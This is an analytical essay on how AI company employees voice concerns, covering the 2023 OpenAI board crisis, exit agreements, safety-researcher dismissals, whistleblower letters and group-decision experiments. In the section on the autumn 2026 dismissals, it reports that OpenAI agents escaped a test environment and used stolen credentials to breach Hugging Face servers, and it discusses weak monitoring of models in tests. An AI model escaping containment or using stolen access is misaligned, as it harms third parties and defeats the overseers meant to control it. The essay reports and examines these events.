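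Asked why he had not contacted the people the memo named, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me." He had fully believed Murati. He told Eddy that he had since learned no facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, but that he now saw second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". Much of the evidence in the 52 pages of screenshots had passed through one witness, though a reader might think it came from many. The directors' own observations, such as those about the startup fund, were a separate source and made the case stronger than the memo alone.

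The memo suggested that the directors might want to talk to certain colleagues, but Sutskever recalled no discussion of doing so. The directors could easily have checked some of the claims without accusing anyone. For example, the safety board's records should have shown which enhancements it had approved. Interviews were riskier because Altman would probably have heard about them, and Sutskever expected him to shut the discussions down. The directors kept the matter secret, but they had checked little of what they had been told before they acted.

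### Five days in November

On November 16, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They announced the decision publicly the next day, explaining only that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They may have kept the explanation brief partly because detailed examples could have exposed the executives who had supplied them. But employees then had to weigh one sentence from directors they rarely saw against their own experience of Altman.

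According to Toner, Murati said she would not serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and showed no interest in telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, but "she didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati's text messages show that she was working against the board. On the night of November 19, she told Altman she hoped that Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, could help undo the board's choice of a new chief executive. A few hours later, she told a Microsoft executive that they were close to getting the board to resign.

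This looks inconsistent, and Field thinks Murati's documents mostly confuse her own story. But Murati may simply have wanted the board to know about a problem without wanting the remedy it chose. She testified that she had been asking Altman to lead clearly and stop undermining her, whereas Sutskever had wanted him dismissed. The directors may have treated the two as if they supported the same plan, though nothing in the testimony settles this.

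Over the weekend, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that it would be consistent. The board also briefly discussed a merger in which OpenAI's rival Anthropic would take over its leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and remembered the other directors as much more supportive. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

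On Sunday, November 19, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider, and said in a second statement that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Murati told Nadella that she was not putting her name on it. Microsoft had meanwhile offered to hire the whole staff. More than 750 employees, nearly everyone at the company, signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman came back. Murati's signature was the first. Sutskever later testified that he signed too because he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed". On November 21, the company agreed to rehire Altman.

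Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". The warning had passed through every step from noticing to acting, but the action failed because the people it affected had not seen the evidence.

### What the staff letter reveals

The letter is good evidence that nearly all employees preferred Altman's return to the alternative that Monday, a company without most of its staff. But it is poor evidence of whether they thought he was honest, because the two people who had done most to persuade the directors that he wasn't both signed it.

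Employees could have signed the letter for many reasons. Some surely trusted Altman and thought the board had treated him unjustly. Others could have shared the board's doubts and still signed, because the letter criticized how the board had dismissed him. Colleagues could see who had signed, and once most of them had, anyone who refused would have stood out to a chief executive who looked likely to return. If employees privately doubted Altman, the letter would also have encouraged pluralistic ignorance, by leading each doubter to think they were alone.

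Employees also had a financial reason, because they had been expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have ended it. While Microsoft was discussing hiring the staff, Lightcap estimated in a text message that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's shares. The $25 billion averages about $33 million each for 750 people, although the real holdings must have been very unequal. By that estimate, Sutskever's stake was worth about $4 billion, but he testified that he had not been concerned about losing it.

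The financial motive is easy to exaggerate. If employees believed that Microsoft would pay for their shares, they risked less by threatening to leave, but they also had less financial reason to want Altman back at OpenAI. Employees who stood to gain from his return could also have wanted it for other reasons.

Under this much pressure, signing was weak evidence that an employee trusted Altman. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of employees distrusted him, and that 95% of them signed, compared with 99% of those who trusted him. About 98% of all employees would then have signed, and 29% of the signatories would have distrusted him. If only 5% of employees had distrusted him, about 99% would have signed, so the two lists would have been almost the same length. An anonymous poll could have asked employees separately whether they wanted Altman back and whether they believed what he told them,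 but nobody appears to have published one.

### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including Sutskever, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. The firm found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

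These two conclusions are compatible because a board may lawfully dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, even if his conduct does not require it to. The summary criticizes the directors for acting quickly, without giving key stakeholders advance notice, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman an opportunity to respond. Bret Taylor, the new chair, said the review had found that the directors acted in good faith but did not anticipate the instability that followed (OODA Loop, 2024).

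The finding about safety need not conflict with McCauley's testimony, even though several of her examples involved safety reviews, because a director can object to false statements about a review without believing that the model is dangerous. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify as an expert, said that if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and falsely told others that it needed none, a board could not accept that even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming those facts and had no role in establishing them.

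According to the summary, WilmerHale concluded that the November 17 announcement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This confirms that the directors dismissed Altman for the reason they gave, but leaves open whether that reason was true. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot see which incidents the lawyers examined or what they concluded about each.

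McCauley also doubted that Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director and because, as she recalled, Taylor himself may have mentioned his many connections to Altman. Taylor and the economist Larry Summers had joined the board after the dismissal and oversaw the review. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt either man's independence. Along with the findings, OpenAI announced a whistleblower hotline for anonymous reports. Murati and Sutskever already had direct access to directors, so a hotline would not have solved their problem.

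### Altman's and OpenAI's answer

At the trial, Altman testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" and had returned because he cared about the mission and the people, according to California Insider. Musk's lawyer reminded him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, the Mendocino Voice reports.

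OpenAI's lawyers offered a fuller defence through their questions to Sutskever. He agreed that the process had been rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. The lawyers also suggested that Toner had divided loyalties. In October 2023 she had published an article that criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. She had once been associated with Open Philanthropy, whose former head, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Sutskever thought the article close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. Shortly before he helped Toner remove Altman, he had told Altman that he supported removing her from the board, so Altman would have had little reason to see him as a critic.

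Some of the memo's examples also look weaker under questioning. In one entry, about setting people against each other, Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting a demand by Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive, to run all research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever's overall sense was that the demand was unfair and Altman should have rejected it outright. That is a complaint about indecision, and an employee who watches a manager avoid a conflict may honestly remember it as deceit.

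Sutskever now runs a company that competes with OpenAI, but when he testified he still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. He had financial reasons to be gentle with Altman, which makes his criticism somewhat more credible. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports OpenAI's argument that Musk sued mainly to undermine a competitor of his own AI company. That is a reason for caution about how his lawyers selected and presented the evidence, but the memo and Murati's complaints were both written before he sued.

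In May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted the jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The claims were about OpenAI's charitable mission and Musk's donations. The verdict did not decide whether Altman had been candid with his directors in 2023.

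## Exit agreements, dismissals and public departures at AI companies

Several safety researchers left OpenAI in the months after the board crisis, and some would not say why. In May 2024, outsiders learned that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a contract that forbade them to criticize the company.

### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which vested over several years. Vested equity normally belongs to the employee, much like wages already earned. At OpenAI, an employee could lose it by leaving:

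1. OpenAI gave the departing employee 60 days to sign a release.
2. Anyone who signed promised never to criticize the company and to keep the agreement itself secret.
3. Anyone who refused, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity.

OpenAI was privately owned, so former staff could usually sell their equity only in sales the company arranged, and it could exclude people from those sales.

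Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign the agreement. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. AIWI puts the equity he risked by refusing at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. Under the agreement, someone who signed could lose as much equity for a mild remark about management as for a warning of catastrophe.

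The secrecy clause also made it hard to interpret the silence of people who did sign. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people who leave a company have a serious concern about it. If half of those 20 say so publicly, 90 people stay silent, and 10 of them (11%) have a concern. If an agreement deters all but one of the 20, 19 of the 99 silent leavers (19%) have a concern, almost the same share as among all leavers. Outsiders can then learn almost nothing from a leaver's silence, but those who don't know about the agreement will still find it reassuring.

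Kokotajlo mentioned his refusal on the forum LessWrong, and journalists soon obtained the terms. Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision allowing it to do so should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Reporters then found his signature on company papers from April 2023 that gave OpenAI this power, though a chief executive may sign such papers without reading every clause. Within about a week of the first reports, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticize the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

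Altman's point that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's equity offers limited reassurance, because a company doesn't need to carry out a threat if everyone complies. AIWI cites an estimate from LessWrong that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. Others may have been released but had no reason to announce it.

In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's earlier agreements and its efforts to correct them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). Senators also sent the company questions. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, thought the senators' requests were "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect, Whistleblower Network News reports.

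OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms, which mainly restricted opinions, but kept its confidentiality rules, which restrict the disclosure of facts. Those rules still bound Kokotajlo even though he had refused to sign the release. After May 2024, a former employee could call OpenAI reckless without risking her equity, but she could still be sued for describing the unpublished test result that had convinced her, unless a law protected the disclosure.

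### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people, until OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He gave his account in an interview that June, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner said he had written an internal memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most valuable secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some of the directors, and human resources formally warned him for doing so.

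The company said it dismissed him over a leak. Some months earlier, he had asked three outside researchers to comment on a document about safety and security measures. He said he had checked it for sensitive material first and that sharing such documents was normal at the time. He also said the company told him that if he had not sent the security memo, it would have warned him about the leak instead of dismissing him.

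OpenAI said that his concerns, including those he took to the board, had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims. People outside the company cannot easily determine which account is right. Technical staff at several frontier companies raised similar security concerns in interviews with Gladstone, so he was probably not alone. But an employee with a justified concern can also have broken the rules, and an employer can dismiss someone for both reasons.

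Colleagues who believed him would have concluded that even telling the directors, whose job is to supervise the company, could count against them, while those who believed OpenAI would have concluded only that they should be more careful with documents. A dismissal can therefore frighten some employees much more than others, depending on whom they trust.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that prevent criticism about risks, create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization, and support open criticism. They also asked the companies to promise not to retaliate against people who publish confidential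 information about risks "after other processes have failed" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

The fourth request went furthest because it covered facts as well as opinions. It would have protected a researcher who published an alarming test result after her managers and the board had ignored it. A company has good reason to hesitate before promising this, since the employee would decide for herself that the other processes had failed, and the published result might help a competitor or a criminal.

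Seven of the thirteen signed by name. AIWI lists them as Kokotajlo, four other former OpenAI employees, and one current and one former employee of Google DeepMind. The other six were therefore all from OpenAI, and no current OpenAI employee gave their name. The anonymous signatories did not feel safe enough to identify themselves, even though each signed with twelve others, eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton endorsed the letter, and it accused no individual.

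OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It said staff already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline, which it had announced only three months earlier.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the letter's signatories for calling OpenAI reckless without offering many details. The signatories had partly answered this in the letter, where they complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. But readers could not tell whether they were keeping alarming details secret or had few details to give.

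### The dismissals of autumn 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. On October 1, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team.

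OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not publish the details.

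According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the three described their dismissals differently. Korbak said the company told him verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody finished removing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, much as Aschenbrenner had said of himself in 2024.

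Later in October, OpenAI was reported to have checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organization Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The company suspected them of leaking model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

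Disappearing messages are ambiguous evidence. People who leak secrets have a reason to use them, but so do people who worry that their employer will misread an innocent conversation. Deleting the messages also removes the record that could have cleared the sender. Sutskever used a disappearing email to send OpenAI's directors his memo about Altman.

OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks, since police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. A company can also have good reasons not to publish evidence from an internal investigation, which may contain the secrets it is trying to protect. But without more detail, outsiders cannot judge whether the three broke an important rule, a minor one or none.

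It also leaves their former colleagues unsure what to avoid. If OpenAI had announced that someone sent a particular kind of file to an outsider, the others could just stop sending such files. Since they know only that the case involved sensitive information and an outside safety group, a cautious employee may stop talking to outside safety groups altogether. That would also hurt the company, because METR cannot investigate an incident well if OpenAI's staff are afraid to answer its questions.

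The three dismissed researchers addressed a four-page letter, published on October 8, to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" and afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. They may well have heard this from friends inside the company, but they are not neutral witnesses because they dispute their own dismissals, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff from before and after. The claim is still plausible even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, because the effect on colleagues depends on what those colleagues believe happened.

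The law would probably not have reassured those colleagues. Charlie Bullock of the research organization LawAI said that Californian law generally protects people who report to the government or within their own company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He thought the law probably shouldn't protect the latter, and was withholding judgement on the dismissals until more facts were known (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

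On October 29, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They gave OpenAI until November 13 to answer 11 sets of questions, including ones about what the three had shared and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

Their letter also drew attention to an earlier warning that the New York Times had reported. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The warning was specific, concerned a current practice, and reached people who could act on it. Their reported answer did not dispute the problem, so they seem to have believed the warning but not acted on it.

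OpenAI later tested new monitoring software on a replay of the incident, and the software flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests the two employees were right that better monitoring could have helped, although people who build a monitor after an incident already know what it needs to catch.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

A month before the researchers' letter, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a much broader accusation. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In September 2026, he wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that neither of his employers was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that he said OpenAI's staff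 had failed to take in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but felt trapped in a race.

Two people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade, and that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

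It is remarkable for managers to write this about their employer's product, but less so at Anthropic than elsewhere. Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most worried about AI, so Hubinger and Marks were mostly being frank about something it already acknowledged. Even at OpenAI, the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written the day before Coxon's announcement that a race towards self-improving AI was risky, and that he favoured both voluntary steps and binding rules to slow it.

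The letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026, raised a similar concern and called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. By September, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had put their names to it, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

Outsiders learn little about a particular company when one of its researchers says they fear human extinction. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance to human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. If researchers at careful and careless companies are about equally likely to express this fear, hearing it doesn't help anyone tell which kind of company they work for. A statement that a company cut its safety tests from months to days would help much more.

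### The cases that AIWI collected

Statements that specific do reach the public, but most are anonymous. AIWI's collection of 22 cases includes 16 in which insiders spoke anonymously to journalists, all between March 2025 and February 2026. Some said that OpenAI had cut the safety evaluations of its leading models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. More than 30 current and former workers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reported that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of children when users asked for them. Insiders also disclosed a 200-page Meta document that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors, and 44 state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies.

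The six named cases are more varied. They include Kokotajlo and the other "Right to Warn" signatories, as well as Frances Haugen, who disclosed Facebook's internal research on the harm its products caused. Jack Poulson resigned from Google after spending about a month seeking answers internally about a censored search engine for China. Others had worked at Tesla, Microsoft and Google's AI ethics group. Only the "Right to Warn" case was mainly about the dangers of the most advanced AI models.

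Everyone in the six named cases tried internal channels first, and AIWI found some change at the company in every case. Three of the six people founded organizations to hold AI companies to account, and one still works for the company they criticized. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two court cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed.

These patterns are easy to overread because AIWI drew only on public sources, which omit concerns that never became public. Suppose that in each of two industries, 200 employees take a serious concern to their managers. In the first, managers fix the problem in 120 cases, 70 employees give up, and ten go public. In the second, managers fix the problem in 20 cases, 170 employees give up, and ten go public. A collection of public cases would contain ten from each industry, and in all of them the person would have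 tried internal channels without success, even though those channels worked six times as often in the first industry.

The collection is therefore good evidence against the belief that whistleblowers usually rush to the press, at least among people who later give their names. It cannot show how often internal channels work. The finding that every named case led to change is similarly weak because people remember and write about disclosures that had an effect. AIWI also did not ask the companies to confirm or dispute the accounts.

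AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting now far outpaces public disclosure. The 16 anonymous cases in one year, compared with six named cases over a much longer period, do suggest a shift. But an anonymous story can appear within days, while several of the named cases took years to develop, and some of the recent anonymous sources may yet identify themselves. OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 anonymous cases and xAI for five, which could reflect worse conduct, more willing sources or closer attention from reporters.

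### General fears and particular suspicions

These episodes make it possible to test, roughly, whether staff voice general fears about AI more freely than suspicions about particular people or decisions.

| Who spoke | Position at the time | How they spoke | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and Marks, 2026 | Employed at Anthropic | Publicly, by name | Extinction, and the lack of a plan to prevent it |
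| "Pacing the Frontier" signatories, 2026 | Employed at several companies | In a joint public letter | The speed of AI development across the industry |
| OpenAI signatories of "Right to Warn", 2024 | Some employed, some not | Publicly; current staff only anonymously | The right to criticize |
| Former OpenAI staff, 2025 | Had left | Publicly, by name | OpenAI's plan to free its business from non-profit control |
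| Sutskever and Murati, 2023 | Employed at OpenAI | Confidentially, to directors | Altman's honesty |
| Two OpenAI employees, 2026 | Employed | Internally, to executives | Poor monitoring of models in tests |
| Sources in AIWI's anonymous cases, 2025–26 | Current and former staff | Anonymously, to journalists | Particular tests, products and documents |

The cases support the idea only for public statements. Insiders did voice specific suspicions, but usually in confidence or after they had left. No row in the table shows a current employee publicly accusing a named colleague or revealing an undisclosed decision. "Right to Warn" is a partial exception, because OpenAI's current staff signed anonymously even though the letter was general. They signed within weeks of the reports about the exit agreements, which may have made even a general complaint seem dangerous.

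KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* (2026) describes three events at OpenAI in a single week of February 2026. An engineer posted that he could "finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing", apparently referring to job losses. A researcher resigned over the company's plan for advertising in ChatGPT and explained why in the New York Times. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed the release of erotic content on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

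People who leave a company do not always criticize it in specific terms. Jan Leike, who had led the superalignment team with Sutskever, wrote on leaving in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power (Axios, 2024, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*). Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, resigned that October. He complained that OpenAI restricted what he could publish, but he mostly criticized AI companies in general. Fortune (2024) reports that he also listed Altman among the people who had commented on drafts of his post. Showing a draft to the chief executive may help a critic get the facts right, but it may also lead him to soften his criticism.

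Fear is only one possible explanation for the pattern. Confidentiality rules forbid an employee to publish the facts behind a suspicion but allow her to say that she is worried about extinction. A specific accusation can harm an innocent person, so a fair-minded employee will want more evidence before making it publicly. Far fewer people can make one, since perhaps three employees have seen a given test log, while thousands can have an opinion about superintelligence. These explanations call for different remedies, and a handful of well-known episodes can't show how much each one matters.

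### What a joint letter can do

Someone who signs a joint letter should risk less than someone who speaks alone, because an employer can dismiss one critic more easily than hundreds. The cases are consistent with this but don't prove it. Six of the 13 people behind "Right to Warn" stayed anonymous, while "Pacing the Frontier" attracted a hundred times as many signatories. But senior people in the industry were also willing to support the later letter's request, so employees may have felt safe signing because of its content rather than the number of signatories.

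A letter with many signatories can also pressure people who would prefer not to sign, as OpenAI's staff letter probably did in November 2023. By contrast, only a minority of the staff at several big companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", so it was easier to decline, and the signatures are better evidence of what the signatories believed.

Some joint letters do address a particular decision. In 2025, nine former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, signed a letter opposing the company's plan to escape the control of its non-profit parent, and several of them also submitted a court brief, according to Fortune. They had all left the company, and they could criticize the plan without revealing a secret because it was already public. Korbak, Wang and Balesni also wrote together about their own case, but only after OpenAI had dismissed them.

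An employee who has noticed that entries are missing from a test log is in a much harder position. If she circulates a letter about them, any colleague she asks to sign could report her, and most of them cannot vouch for what she saw. To get more signatures, she would have to reduce the letter to a general worry about safety testing, and readers would no longer know to check the log.

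## Experiments on assigned dissenters and pre-mortems

An employee who alone has seen a gap in a test log may not mention it at the next team meeting, or the team may drop the subject after one mention, even if nobody would hold it against her for raising it. Psychologists have found the same pattern in experiments where people had nothing to fear. Researchers have also tested two exercises that might help, assigned dissent and the pre-mortem.

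### Facts that only one person knows

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A's profile contained eight good points, four bad and four neutral. The profiles of B and C each contained four good points, four bad and eight neutral.

Some groups read the complete profiles. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, a different two for each member. In one version, every member also read all of B's good points but only one of his bad ones. B therefore looked best to most members, although together they had enough information to see that A was better. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The instructions warned all the students that their colleagues might have different information.

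| What members read | Number of groups | Members who preferred A before the discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete profiles | 18 | 67% | 83% |
| Partial profiles that favoured B | 21 | 25% | 24% |
| Partial profiles that favoured B for two members and C for the other two | 17 | 21% | 12% |

Only seven of the 38 groups with partial profiles chose A, and all seven included at least two members who had preferred him from the start. Discussion tended to strengthen the initial mistake. Where the profiles favoured B, the share of members who preferred him rose from 61% to 75%. After the discussion, members also remembered more of the winner's good points, which most had already known, but not significantly more of his faults, which their colleagues could have told them.

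Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose each of the four members has a 30% chance of remembering and mentioning a fact they know. The chance that somebody mentions it is 76% (1 − 0.7⁴) if all four know it, but only 30% if one does. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, and most of the facts scattered among the members were ones that should have changed their minds. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) add in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* that members may have too much to remember.

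These students had no boss to offend and no equity to lose, so a company could have high psychological safety and its employees could still fail to share facts this way. But Stasser and Titus left out extremely undesirable attributes to keep the profiles realistic. A student who knew a candidate was a thief would probably have mentioned it. A gap in a log is more like the mild facts in the experiment, because its importance becomes clear only when someone else explains what should have been there.

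Groups make better decisions when members bring out facts that the others don't know. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts that everyone knew, but only the amount of discussion of facts that not everyone knew affected the quality of their decisions.

Two other experiments, both using a murder mystery or a similar criminal case, suggest when people share more information. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* found that, when members held different clues, groups that believed they had enough evidence to solve the case did better than groups that believed they could only make a judgement. A team reviewing an AI model might therefore do better with a question that has a definite answer, such as whether every scheduled test ran, than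 with "Are we comfortable with this?" Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, found that groups containing people who already knew each other pooled scattered clues better than groups of strangers did.

Stasser and Titus expected groups to find the hidden answer more often if their members initially disagreed, but the groups split between B and C did no better. Later experiments did find a benefit from initial disagreement, even when nobody started with the right answer, and the groups that disagreed discussed the problem more intensively. Can an organization get the same benefit by telling somebody to disagree?

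### Assigning someone to argue against the plan

Researchers have mostly tested two ways of assigning dissent. In devil's advocacy, a person or subgroup criticizes a proposal. In dialectical inquiry, a second subgroup develops a rival proposal from opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with ordinary consensus-seeking among MBA students who worked in groups on a business case. Both methods produced better recommendations and brought out better assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry brought out the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their group, more willing to work with it again and more ready to accept its decision.

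Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry do not differ reliably in their results. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a loosely defined planning task. Devil's advocacy led to better assumptions, but the groups using it took longer to finish their plans. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than unchallenged expert advice, but found no clear difference between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry.

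The lower satisfaction that Schweiger and colleagues found matters more in a company than in a classroom, because the students never had to carry out their decisions or work together for years afterward. A manager who gets a slightly better plan but a resentful team may reasonably decide not to use a devil's advocate next time.

### Whether the dissenter has to mean it

An authentic dissenter argues against a plan because they believe it is wrong. To test whether this matters, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues kept the arguments the same and varied only whether the speaker appeared to believe them. Participants discussed how much compensation an injured person should receive, and saw arguments that they thought came from other people but that the researchers had written in advance. In the design described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018),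 two supposed colleagues agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. In some conditions, a third argued for a high figure, which was presented either as a sincere opinion or as the work of a devil's advocate appointed by the experimenter.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate mainly led them to think of more support for the view they already held, while the sincere dissenter led them to think more broadly. The arguments were identical, so the difference must have come from what participants believed about B.

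In a further experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared authentic dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group did not know, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. They counted and rated the solutions that people proposed. Authentic dissent produced better results than all three, so even a person who believed the argument had less effect when the group knew that someone had assigned it.

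Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) tested the same question on 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies, which makes their experiment more relevant to workplaces than most. They asked each person which option they preferred in a decision, then formed groups of three in which either everyone agreed or one person disagreed with the other two. Half the groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. They measured whether each group looked mainly for information that supported its favourite option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did, partly because it made the group less confident.

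One reason for the difference is that an assigned dissenter would object to a good plan as readily as to a bad one, so the objection itself is no evidence of a problem, and listeners can learn only from the reasons given. When a respected colleague objects without being asked, the objection itself is evidence, because she would probably have kept quiet about a good plan. Another reason, which Nemeth gives in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that nobody can really argue with a person who is only pretending to disagree. A group may also feel that it has dealt with the opposing view because someone recited it.

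An assigned dissenter also usually doesn't know the decisive fact. Someone told on Monday to criticize Friday's launch will think of the objections any intelligent person could, but he won't know that entries are missing from the log unless the colleague who noticed tells him.

Defenders of the practice can reply that the role gives cover to people with real doubts. An engineer who would never say "I think these results are wrong" can say "Let me play devil's advocate" and describe the same problem. In the Behavioral Scientist interview, Nemeth notes that a majority draws much of its power from being unanimous, and that one challenger frees others to speak, even if the challenger is wrong. An assigned dissenter could also free others in this way.

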